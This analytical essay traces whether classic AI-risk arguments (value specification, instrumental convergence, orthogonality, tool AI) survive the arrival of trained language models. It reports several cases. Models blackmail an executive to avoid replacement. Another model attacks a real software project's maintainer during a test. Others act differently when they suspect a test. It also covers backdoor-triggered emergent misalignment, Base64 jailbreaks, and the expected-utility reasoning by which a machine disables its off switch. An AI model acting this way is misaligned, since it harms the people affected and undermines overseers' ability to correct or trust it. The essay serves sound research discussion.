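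Another claim is that values learned from examples may fail in new conditions. This claim applies to any trained system and does not depend on the belief that programmers would write the goal or the belief that machines would understand language only late. Hibbard's 2001 plan treated the goal as a separate part that engineers install, but Yudkowsky repeated the objection in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) for any machine that learns its values from pictures of happy people. His catastrophic version also assumes that the machine becomes powerful enough to create the new conditions itself before anyone notices and corrects the fault. That would be much more likely if capability jumped suddenly than if it grew slowly, with many chances to test.

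The third claim, that understanding human values does not make a machine care about them, assumes that the machine understands people well, so the belief that machines would learn language late cannot support it. People can also understand what others want without caring about it, as a skilled swindler does with a victim. But Bensinger's reason for thinking that programmers could not use the machine's understanding depended on both beliefs. He assumed that they would write the goal first and that the machine would understand it later. If a machine learns to understand ordinary language while it is still weak, its makers can use that understanding during training, although they still have to find a way to make it govern what the machine does.

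## Did language models that follow instructions answer the argument about values?

By 2023, anyone could ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, how to help a mother trapped in a fire and get sensible advice, such as calling the fire brigade, even though OpenAI had not listed everything people care about in a rescue. Some readers concluded that the old argument about values had failed, but most of the people who had made the argument thought it still held.

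### How companies train models to follow intent

A network that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because some of the pages it learned from were exam papers. Companies therefore train it further.

The standard method uses human ratings. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3:

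1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that predicted the rankings.
3. GPT-3 answered more requests, and training adjusted its weights so that its answers scored higher. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the version that had learned by imitation.

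If one answer scores d points more than another, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer it with probability:

1/(1 + e^(−d))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a contractor will prefer the first is 50%. If the first scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. The contractors preferred answers from a network with 1.3 billion weights, trained using these scores, to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

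Companies also use written principles to train models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a short list of rules in plain English. A model then compared pairs of answers using such rules, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmfulness.

Neither method requires anyone to define "harmful" in a programming language. The network has already learned roughly what the word covers from its training text. A reward model resembles a utility function in that it gives each answer a number, but it scores replies to requests, not states of the world. Companies use the reward model during training, and the finished assistant has no separate part where an engineer could look up its goal.

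The scores are only estimates of what people like. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that when a model was pushed too hard towards high scores, the scores kept rising but people liked its summaries less. This resembles the smiley-face problem that Yudkowsky raised against Hibbard, though it is small and harmless, and the penalty for drifting helps to limit it.

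### What Barnett claimed

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more hopeful. Many people took him to mean that MIRI had expected AI never to understand human values, but he says repeatedly that he does not believe MIRI expected this.

His argument concerns *value specification*, the problem of giving a machine a usable measure of which outcomes people want. He separated this from getting a machine to pursue high scores on that measure. He believed that MIRI had said both were hard, and that GPT-4 showed value specification was easier than MIRI had thought.

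A machine that understands people's values doesn't automatically provide such a measure, because it might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 gives answers that people can read and check. Barnett thought its judgements of good and bad outcomes were close to an average person's, at least in text. He expected later models, which could also take in images and other material, to judge any outcome well enough for people to use the answers as a "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those answers, or that the rest of the problem was easy.

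He had several pieces of evidence about what MIRI used to think. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's MIRI colleague, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used as an example the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. A MIRI reference page went further and suggested that a function that took a physical description of the universe and returned its true value would probably solve the whole problem.

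One could object that GPT-4 is only about as good a moral judge as a person, and that MIRI wanted something better. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky's story about the fire doesn't require better judgement than a person's. The story concerns the judgements "you would make", all of which a human brain already contains.

Barnett suspected that MIRI was pessimistic about specification largely because it believed machines would learn to understand language late, which implied that their understanding would come too late to help.

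### What Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares replied

All three answered in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would approve of. He distinguished what a machine can predict from what it prefers. He wrote that good predictions help to give a machine the right preferences only in the way that smooth ball bearings would help somebody build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was refuting a claim that Barnett had explicitly said he was not making.

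Another commenter then restated Barnett's position, with Barnett's agreement, as the claim that values may be complicated, but a programmer can now point to them with a very short program that asks GPT what is good. Bensinger answered that a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up. People have always been able to consult other people, and nobody thinks this solves the problem of controlling a superintelligence.

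The comparison with a phone call overlooks that a language model can judge many answers during training and be part of the system it judges. A stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the case. Bensinger was still right to ask for a specific way of using the judge. Training with a reward model or written principles is one such way, although it works only to the extent that the resulting behaviour remains reliable.

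Soares agreed, in a passage Barnett quotes, that one possible support for the old argument does not apply to language models. This was the idea that humanity would be "completely foreign" to the machine, for example because the machine was a mathematically simple seed AI that had developed with little exposure to people. But Soares did not particularly recall anyone making that argument. He remembered people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they value, "but the hard bit is in making it care". He also recalled predicting in late 2021 or early 2022 that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions, so the models' success did not surprise him.

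The old documents give each side some support. Soares warned in the abstract of his paper on value learning that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. MIRI's 2017 research agenda makes the same point and adds that writing out the operators' full intentions for a machine would be implausible, if not impossible. MIRI thus expected value specification to be hard, as Barnett says, but it also warned about the harder problem that Soares and Yudkowsky now emphasise, getting a machine to act on the intentions it understands.

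They disagree mostly about how much specification mattered. Soares put choosing something worth aiming at, which includes specification, at less than a fifth of the difficulty. But a reader of the 2017 talk could easily have gotten a different impression. Bensinger admitted in the comments that MIRI should have been more explicit about how hard it is to make a system pursue the goal its makers chose.

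One reply in the thread, apparently also Yudkowsky's, described language models as a "small update in favor" of success, because sentences that people can read might become central to a machine's thinking. The reply described the success of deep learning as a huge update in the other direction, because people can't see what happens inside the networks.

### Is a model's judgement good enough to aim at?

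Soares also doubted that GPT-4 had solved even the specification problem. A model can know that you should call an ambulance for a woman in labour if your car has a flat tyre, but he wrote that the difficult part is finding concepts that remain good when a very powerful machine pursues them as far as it can.

A judge can give good advice about a few plans but still be a poor guide for a machine that searches for the highest-scoring plan. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a judge is wrong about one plan in 10,000 and gives that bad plan a higher score than any good one. If the judge chooses among ten plans, there is about a 0.1% chance that one of them is such a plan. A machine that searches 100,000 plans is almost certain to find at least one, and it will then choose a bad plan. Stiennon and colleagues saw a mild form of this with their summaries.

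Soares thought the best approach was probably indirect, telling the machine to work out what people would want instead of trying to describe it. He thought this would work much worse if the machine consulted a language model's picture of a human than if it consulted a careful human, because a small flaw in how the model reasons about ethics could grow into a large difference in its conclusions.

Barnett and Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2024. Barnett argued that if people had a reliable function for rating outcomes, a machine would only have to be aimed at that function, which is a much simpler target than the whole of human morality. Yudkowsky objected that the function would have to exist physically, perhaps as a person pressing a button, and the machine may learn that drugging the person or seizing the button works just as well. Barnett thought this pessimism unwarranted because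 checking work is usually easier than producing it, and he expected supervisors with good tools to stay in control and judge a machine's work accurately.

Both positions depend on how much more capable the machine is than its supervisors. Barnett's is plausible for present systems, because their supervisors can often check the results. Yudkowsky's objection applies most clearly to a machine that can overpower or deceive its supervisors. GPT-4's good answers to moral questions do not show which situation people will eventually face.

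The target may also be smaller than either of them assumed. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that much of an AI's safety can come from refusing opportunities for "rogue behavior", even if the AI doesn't share people's long-term aims. This refusal need not resemble human morality, but it has to work on every dangerous input the AI actually meets. Yudkowsky also wanted a smaller target than all of morality, and suggested concepts such as low impact and corrigibility, which roughly means that a machine lets people correct it. He said these were missing from the training data because people do not hold them as values. Another commenter pointed out that people write about them, so a model can learn what they mean.

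In some work, the old problem is largely unchanged. A program that learns by trial and error needs a reward, and somebody may have to write that reward in code. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* challenges readers to write a reward function that would give an AI the overall goal of supporting human well-being, and then to hear how a machine could exploit it. A language model can act as the judge in place of the code, but the program can then exploit the model's mistakes.

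The claim that nobody can write human values down as a short set of rules is probably still true, but it now gives little reason to expect disaster from assistants trained on text, because their makers don't have to write such rules. In a later comment, Barnett argued this from the models' behaviour alone. People around 2015 often imagined an AI that followed an instruction to a disastrous literal extreme, but language models usually do what the user meant.

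### Do trained values hold in new situations?

Bensinger gave a reason to expect values to be harder to train than knowledge. He argued that reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs. A machine that reasons badly about chemistry will probably also reason badly about economics, so training on many subjects keeps correcting the same faults. But a machine with the wrong values can still be excellent at both subjects. Suppose its makers want it to fill the universe with diamonds, but it wants to calculate digits of pi. If it works out that producing diamonds will please its makers, it will behave just like a machine that wants diamonds, and training will have nothing to correct. He also argued that having half of human values creates no pressure to acquire the rest.

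The commenter 1a3orn replied that training corrects whatever its designers choose to penalise. If half the examples concern good conduct, training penalises bad conduct just as it penalises factual errors. As the network learns the basics, correcting its remaining mistakes teaches it finer distinctions. For instance, a model that has learned never to lie can learn from further examples that lying to a murderer may be acceptable.

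Researchers have since tested how far training a model on one kind of behavior affects its behavior elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and does not mention the security holes. None of the examples involved ethics or advice. They then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to the same questions.

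In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same kind of code but did not become hostile elsewhere, so the hostility depended on the apparent purpose of the code. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only if a particular phrase appeared in the request. Afterwards it gave hostile answers only when that phrase was present, so somebody who tested it without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

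This result fits neither side's view well. Bensinger doubted that values come in bundles, but in this model one kind of bad conduct brought others with it. 1a3orn expected designers to get the conduct they rewarded, but the model showed hostility that nobody had rewarded. The 20% figure comes from questions chosen because they brought out the effect, so it does not measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

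Helpful behavior can generalize too. OpenAI's contractors worked almost entirely on requests in English, and few of those concerned computer code. Ouyang and colleagues found that the trained model could still answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although it occasionally replied in English. This supports Barnett's side, because the training to follow intent carried over to kinds of requests that the contractors had hardly covered. But those requests were harmless, so the result shows little about how a model behaves when someone wants it to do damage.

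Training to refuse harmful requests generalized less reliably. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) rewrote such requests in Base64, which encodes data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 could read the encoded text and sometimes complied with requests that it refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues suggested that a model learns to read many kinds of text in its original training, but its safety training covers far fewer, so it can understand some requests that it hasn't learned to refuse.

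Yudkowsky's claim that values learned from examples may fail in new conditions therefore still stands, and the evidence for it is much better than what he had in 2008. The catastrophic version of his claim, in which a machine becomes too powerful to correct before anyone notices the fault, remains untested. In each of these experiments, researchers found the fault while people could still retrain the model.

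### Knowing and caring

Some participants in the debate doubted that anyone could tell whether GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences or also had them. One asked what evidence from inside a network could justify saying that a model doesn't really care. If training makes a model less inclined to flatter users, that looks like some control over its motives, and it is unclear what else would count as such control.

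Vojta Kovarik, who leaned towards MIRI's side, accepted that current models care about people's preferences. In a comment on Barnett's post, he said the question had always been whether powerful AIs would care robustly: whether they would also care about other things, whether their values would carry over correctly to new cases, and whether those values would hold when the AIs pushed much harder towards their goals. He said he would change his mind if, for example, developers could make models that users could not trick into breaking their rules, even without extra filters.

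On this account, "caring" describes how reliably a model acts on what it knows, and researchers can measure at least part of that. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's conduct changed a great deal after training on a few thousand pieces of code, even though that training is unlikely to have erased what the model had learned about human values from an enormous amount of text.

Bensinger was right that knowing values does not guarantee good conduct, which was the point of his slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. Language models have not refuted that claim, but they have weakened his argument that the knowledge would arrive too late to be useful. Bai and colleagues used a model's grasp of principles in plain English to make it less harmful while people could still test and retrain it, an opportunity Bensinger thought programmers would not have.

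## Did the fear of a goal-driven machine depend on a designed goal?

The dispute over values was about which goal a machine would end up with. Another early argument held that the goal hardly mattered, because a capable machine would stop people from switching it off whether it was trying to cure diseases or win at chess. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), basing it on a model of choice that economists had used since the 1940s.

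### Why a chess robot would resist the off switch

In this model, an agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. For each action it could take, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes that action, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

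Suppose a machine runs a factory, and its utility is the number of units the factory makes. Its estimated output is 1,000 units if people leave it running, but there is a 10% chance that someone will shut it down before it has made any. It can prevent this by disabling its off switch, which would reduce output by 10 units.

If the machine leaves the switch alone, its expected total is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900 units. If it disables the switch, its expected total is 1,000 − 10 = 990 units. It therefore disables the switch, even though nobody designed it to fear death, and it would do so as long as this took fewer than 100 units.

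The result does depend on what the goal counts and on what happens after a shutdown:

| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 900 | 990 |
| After a shutdown, another machine takes over and makes 950 units | 995 | 990 |
| The goal subtracts 200 units for interfering with the switch | 900 | 790 |
| The job is a batch of 50 units, finished before anyone could shut the machine down | 50 | 40 |

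The original example assumes that the machine values future output, that nobody else will produce that output, and that the machine places no value on obedience. Changing any of these assumptions can make the machine leave the switch alone, but the changes need care. If the goal awarded 1,100 units for a shutdown, the machine's best option would be to get itself switched off. "Interfering with the switch" would also need a definition that covers talking the operator out of using it, the same problem Yudkowsky found with wishes.

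In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. Roboticists often tell nervous onlookers that they can always unplug a robot, but this one would have a reason to prevent that, because it can't win games while unplugged. If the roboticist kept trying, the robot would have a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. It would also have a reason to get money for chess books and tutors, and its goal doesn't rule out robbing a bank.

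By the same reasoning, the robot would protect its goal. If engineers tried to make it value checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allowed for exceptions. For example, a system facing destruction might accept a changed goal that kept part of the old one.

Omohundro had expected people who heard his argument to start designing safeguards. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, while some people in his audiences stood up "red in the face" to object.

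### Where the goal was supposed to come from

Omohundro's argument did not require programmers to write the goal down. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) said he didn't care whether a system consisted of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, because the same pressures would act on all of them. He said the first version's goal might be "buried, encoded in an algorithm", but the system would later make it explicit, because it would foresee that its future versions would also rewrite themselves and that a vague goal might not survive. For example, without a clear goal to protect, an agent that loved books might accept a malicious suggestion and end up burning them.

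Omohundro also explained why such a system would come to behave as if it had a utility function. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $10 for each move to a city they prefer. After three moves they are back where they started and $30 poorer. According to a theorem that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, an agent can avoid this exploitation only if it acts as though it were maximising expected utility. Omohundro thought that a self-improving AI would search itself for such weaknesses and remove them.

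This is a prediction about where capable systems end up, however they start, so it doesn't assume that programmers wrote their goals. Its weakness is that the theorem rules out very little. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pointed out that a system that never does anything meets the theorem's conditions, and so does one that acts only once or values all outcomes equally. A machine whose strongest preference is to be switched off could also be perfectly consistent. Consistency alone therefore gives a machine no reason to care about the future. In the designs people imagined in 2008, programmers would supply that concern along with the goal, but in a trained system it would have to come from the training or the task.

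### Any goal with any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could apply that skill to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. If the thesis is right, a machine clever enough to outwit its operators would not necessarily be wise enough to drop a silly goal.

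Bostrom's argument allowed for moral truths. Even if everyone who fully grasped them would act on them, a machine might plan extremely well and still lack the ability to grasp them. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

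The thesis has some limits. A very simple machine may be unable to represent a complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent goal of becoming less intelligent may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also noted that a possible combination of intelligence and goal may not be easy to build.

Bostrom paired his orthogonality thesis with a version of Omohundro's argument, which he called instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with many different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people with many different aims fill in tax returns without feeling an urge to do so. He also thought survival might matter less to software than to people, because a program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy as long as something with the same goal carries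 on.

The orthogonality thesis seemed natural to people who pictured the goal as a replaceable part, like the scoring rule in Yudkowsky's chess program that tries to lose its queen. Hutter's AIXI also separates the goal from the planning, because its rewards come from outside. Bostrom had such designs in mind when he wrote about designers who "engineer the goal system", though he also considered machines that inherit their motives from a copied human brain.

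Nobody can replace a language model's goal this way, because training stores knowledge and habits in the same weights. Bostrom's thesis may still be true of all possible machines, but it does not predict which combinations of intelligence and goals training tends to produce. After GPT-4o was trained to write insecure code, it also became hostile on other subjects, which suggests that some traits develop together.

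Bostrom also claimed that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. That was plausible for programs with a goal written into their code, but it is doubtful for language models. They absorb much of the human outlook from their training text, and it is unclear how anyone would train one to pursue only the goal of counting sand.

### Tools instead of agents

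In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that if agents are the danger, people could try to build something else. He made the proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, where he explained why he would not recommend donations to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but doesn't drive the car and has no reason to trick anyone into taking its route.

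Karnofsky called such a program a tool. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would best achieve some result. The tool then shows the user that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. Programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, and Karnofsky expected the same of a general AI.

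He thought a general tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. People could use it to study how to make an agent safe, and test their ideas before relying on them. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute launched an agent whose goal it had proved to be friendly, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof.

Karnofsky also complained that the institute assumed a general AI would be an agent. People had often referred him to Omohundro's 2008 paper for an argument that such an AI would have goals. But the paper defined an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world, so it assumed the claim he doubted.

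Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that "Just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and that somebody has to specify exactly what makes one report better than another for a program. Suppose the program ranks reports by how accurate the user's beliefs are after reading them, and a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. It might report that the patient will soon die whatever anyone does. If the patient despairs and dies by suicide, the disease is gone, the cost is zero and the report was accurate. If the program instead ranks reports by how good their outcomes are, it may give a false report because the user will act well on it.

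Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the suggestions. Deep Blue might recommend a pawn move, but the recommendation was based on a tree of billions of possible lines of play. A more advanced program might offer a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm unaided that the protein would fold as predicted.

The example of the patient applies to a program that chooses its reports by their effect on the user. Google Maps instead ranks routes by things like distance and traffic, whether or not the driver will accept them. Drexler later drew the same distinction, arguing that developers can optimise a system to give good advice without optimising it to get the advice accepted. The problem of checking is harder to avoid, because a person who approves plans without understanding them adds little protection.

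The two men also disagreed about what people would want to build. Karnofsky saw tools as the normal form of software, and Yudkowsky replied with counterexamples. Computers rearrange their memory without the user's approval, cars apply stability control without the driver's, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers leave the human out when getting approval is more trouble than it is worth. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought such people would be ignoring ordinary caution and would not wait for a theory of friendly goals either, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

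### Many services instead of one mind

Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, extended the idea of a tool to the whole economy. He expected general ability to come from a large collection of AI services, each with a limited job. One might translate books and another design spacecraft. Others would develop new services, so AI could speed up its own improvement without any single system rewriting itself or making plans for the world.

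Drexler accepted Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and drew a reassuring conclusion from it. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence. Once it has finished, money, power or survival would be of no further use. In Drexler's view, the argument about the off switch applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration, which practical tasks rarely need. A goal about a narrow subject can still be indefinite in scope and duration. Drexler recalled Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess might turn everything it could reach into chess-playing machinery.

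Drexler thought that ordinary engineering would also keep services narrow. Just as a racing car has no room for a busload of passengers, a service would lack abilities its task doesn't need, because developers who count the cost of computing would remove them. He expected the ability to guide a vehicle to be "reliably absent" from a translation system. He saw little reason for anyone to build a general agent, since services could do everything it would do.

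That forecast failed a year later, when GPT-3 handled many jobs with a single network. Drexler had foreseen that a good translator would need broad knowledge of the world, but not that developers would find it worthwhile to train one broad system and adapt it to many jobs. Developers also went on to sell agents.

Drexler's point about limited tasks has held up better. A company can run one model in many separate sessions, each with its own job, without changing the model's weights. Acquiring the world's resources would not obviously help with most of these jobs. Drexler also recommended having AI systems check one another, and argued that differences in their histories, information and roles would make it hard for them to collude. Copies of a single model are much less diverse than the systems he had in mind.

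He warned that criminals could use services, and that dangerous agents might emerge from combinations of services without anyone intending it.

### How a text predictor became an agent

A language model that has only learned to predict text has no evident goal. Training reduced its errors, but the finished network doesn't try to make the world's text easier to predict. By Karnofsky's test it is a tool, and a more passive one than Google Maps, since it doesn't rank actions for the user.

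Much of the text a language model learns from describes people pursuing goals. To continue a story in which a spy lies to a guard, the model has to predict a lie that would help the spy. Training on human ratings then makes it follow requests, and trial-and-error training that rewards completed tasks makes it better at carrying out long sequences of steps.

After that, turning the model into an agent takes only ordinary software. The software gives the model a task and a set of commands. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next one. This continues until the model reports that it has finished.

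Karnofsky was right that the calculation and the action can be separated. The software can show each command to a person for approval or run it at once, and the difference is a few lines of code. So anyone who has the tool can easily turn it into an agent. Companies have a strong incentive to do this for the reason Yudkowsky gave. A job may take hundreds of commands, and a person who had to approve each one would save little time.

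The written goal has returned in a form few people expected. Users type it into the prompt in ordinary English and can change it for each job. The model's training determines how it interprets the goal and what it will refuse to do to achieve it.

### Do trained models have goals of their own?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions that nobody had written. They listed 500 possible outcomes and repeatedly asked language models to choose between two of them, in both orders. They then gave each outcome a score that could vary a little from one question to the next:

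P(the model chooses A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ² is the variance of that score, and Φ is a standard function that turns the result into a probability. If A's average is one point higher than B's and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose A 84% of the time.

A model that chose at random would have circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, circular preferences were less than 1% as common as other patterns. The scores also fitted the choices of more capable models better. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest score more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also less willing to accept big changes to their future preferences, as Omohundro would have predicted.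 No developer would have chosen some of the models' preferences. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others.

This is good evidence that training can produce consistent preferences that nobody designed, but weaker evidence about what a model will do. The researchers mostly had the models choose between two hypothetical outcomes, and a system can rank outcomes consistently without planning to bring them about.

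Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested behavior more directly in *Agentic Misalignment*, a study from Anthropic. They gave 16 leading models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the prompt gave the model the goal of promoting American industry. The emails revealed that the company had changed its aims and that an executive, who was having an affair, was about to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

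When the model faced neither a conflict over goals nor a threat of replacement, blackmail almost disappeared, which fits the expected-utility model. The results of another variation fit less well. The researchers told the models that the replacement would have the same goal, so blackmail would do little to advance it, as in the factory example where another machine takes over. Some models still chose blackmail. They may have placed some value on their own survival, or reproduced a familiar story in which a threatened AI fights back.

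The scenario was also artificial. The researchers invented the company, put the threat and the secret in the same small set of emails, and left the model few other ways to save its goal. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the trials in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The 96% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would use blackmail in a real office, but the study shows that models could find a harmful means, which no one had suggested, to a goal typed into their instructions.

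Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found evidence on the other side in *The Hot Mess of AI*. A machine that competently pursues the wrong goal should keep making the same kind of mistake, while a muddled one should make different mistakes each time. They separated the two with a standard formula from statistics:

Average squared error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues called the share of a model's error that comes from variance "incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, because its answers average 10.

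Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned. Larger models were usually more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were no better and sometimes worse. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

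But their measure is a ratio, so it can rise even when a model improves in every respect. If bias² falls from 16 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 3, incoherence rises from 20% to 75%. Exam questions also give a model little opportunity to pursue a goal. The results are evidence against the view that a trained model is a near-perfect maximiser, but an unreliable machine can still do harm when its plan works.

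In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm.

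In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which describes how its researchers replayed the scenario. They told the model that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, but it attacked just as often. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

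This incident is closer to Omohundro's bank robbery than to his off switch. The model took a harmful step that served a task people had given it, and being able to describe the harm did not stop it. Drexler's services would have to act within limits, and the incident shows that a limited assignment is not enough to ensure this. It does not show that the model had a lasting goal of its own or was trying to survive.

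### What survives without a written goal

The off-switch argument holds only if a machine chooses actions by their expected results, values results that a shutdown would prevent, and gives too little weight to the harm it does on the way. It doesn't matter whether a programmer wrote the goal, training produced it or a user typed it in. Trained agents now meet the first condition well enough to complete long jobs. They can meet the second for as long as a job lasts, and the blackmail experiments and the July incident show that they sometimes meet the third.

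The claim that nearly every capable machine will behave this way is much less certain. It was most convincing when people imagined a machine with a single open-ended goal, fixed in advance, that it would always protect. Current models are less consistent than that, and most of their tasks come to an end. Omohundro's prediction that a system will make its implicit goals explicit and protect them remains largely untested, because no model yet redesigns itself without human involvement.

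The lack of a written goal also changes what developers can do about the danger. They can train a model to accept shutdown without defining obedience in code, and they can limit how long it runs, what it can access and which commands it can use. But they have to infer its goal from its behaviour, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

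## Did the case for AI risk rest on these beliefs, or does it stand without them?

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky had given similar warnings in the 2000s, when he expected engineers to design the machine part by part, but the new book is about trained neural networks. The warning may have lasted because it never depended on how people would build AI, or because its supporters kept the conclusion and replaced the reasons.

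### "Grown, not crafted"

The book's main claim about current AI is that engineers grow it rather than craft it. They choose a network's layout and training data, and training then sets billions of weights that nobody can interpret well. So engineers can't write a value into the network or look inside to check which values it has.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more offspring, and a taste for sugar and fat helped them survive, but it would have been hard to predict from this that people would one day love ice cream. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay hostile to their book, quotes its claim that there are similar gaps in AI. According to the book, what training teaches an AI may differ from what programmers ask for, the preferences the AI develops may differ from both, and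 the way it satisfies those preferences once it has more power may be different again.

The rest of the argument is older. Omohundro had argued that an AI with almost any goal would want power and would not want people to switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people will get only one try. Engineers can test and correct an AI while it is weak, but once it is strong enough to defeat humanity, their methods have to work in a situation where nobody could test them.

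### Collier's complaint

Clara Collier reviewed the book that month in *More Was Possible*, for *Asterisk* magazine. She wrote that she takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, but that the technology had changed completely since 2008 while "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed".

She pointed out that the book treats the fact that AIs are grown as evidence that they will have strange values, but that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed people would craft them. On her account, his reason then was that an AI would improve itself so quickly that its values would change beyond recognition. If that is still the reason, how engineers made the earlier versions hardly matters, and she could not see why the book devotes a chapter to it.

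Collier also thought growing an AI might make it safer, because today's models learn from human writing, which is full of human values. When they misbehave, their motives often look familiar. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, tried to break up a journalist's marriage and then flew into a jealous rage. Chatbots that flatter their users keep them coming back, which is profitable. Collier wrote that by 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, open hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare. She agreed that the fixes for a 2023 chatbot might not work on a much more capable system, but she thought the book should have mentioned them.

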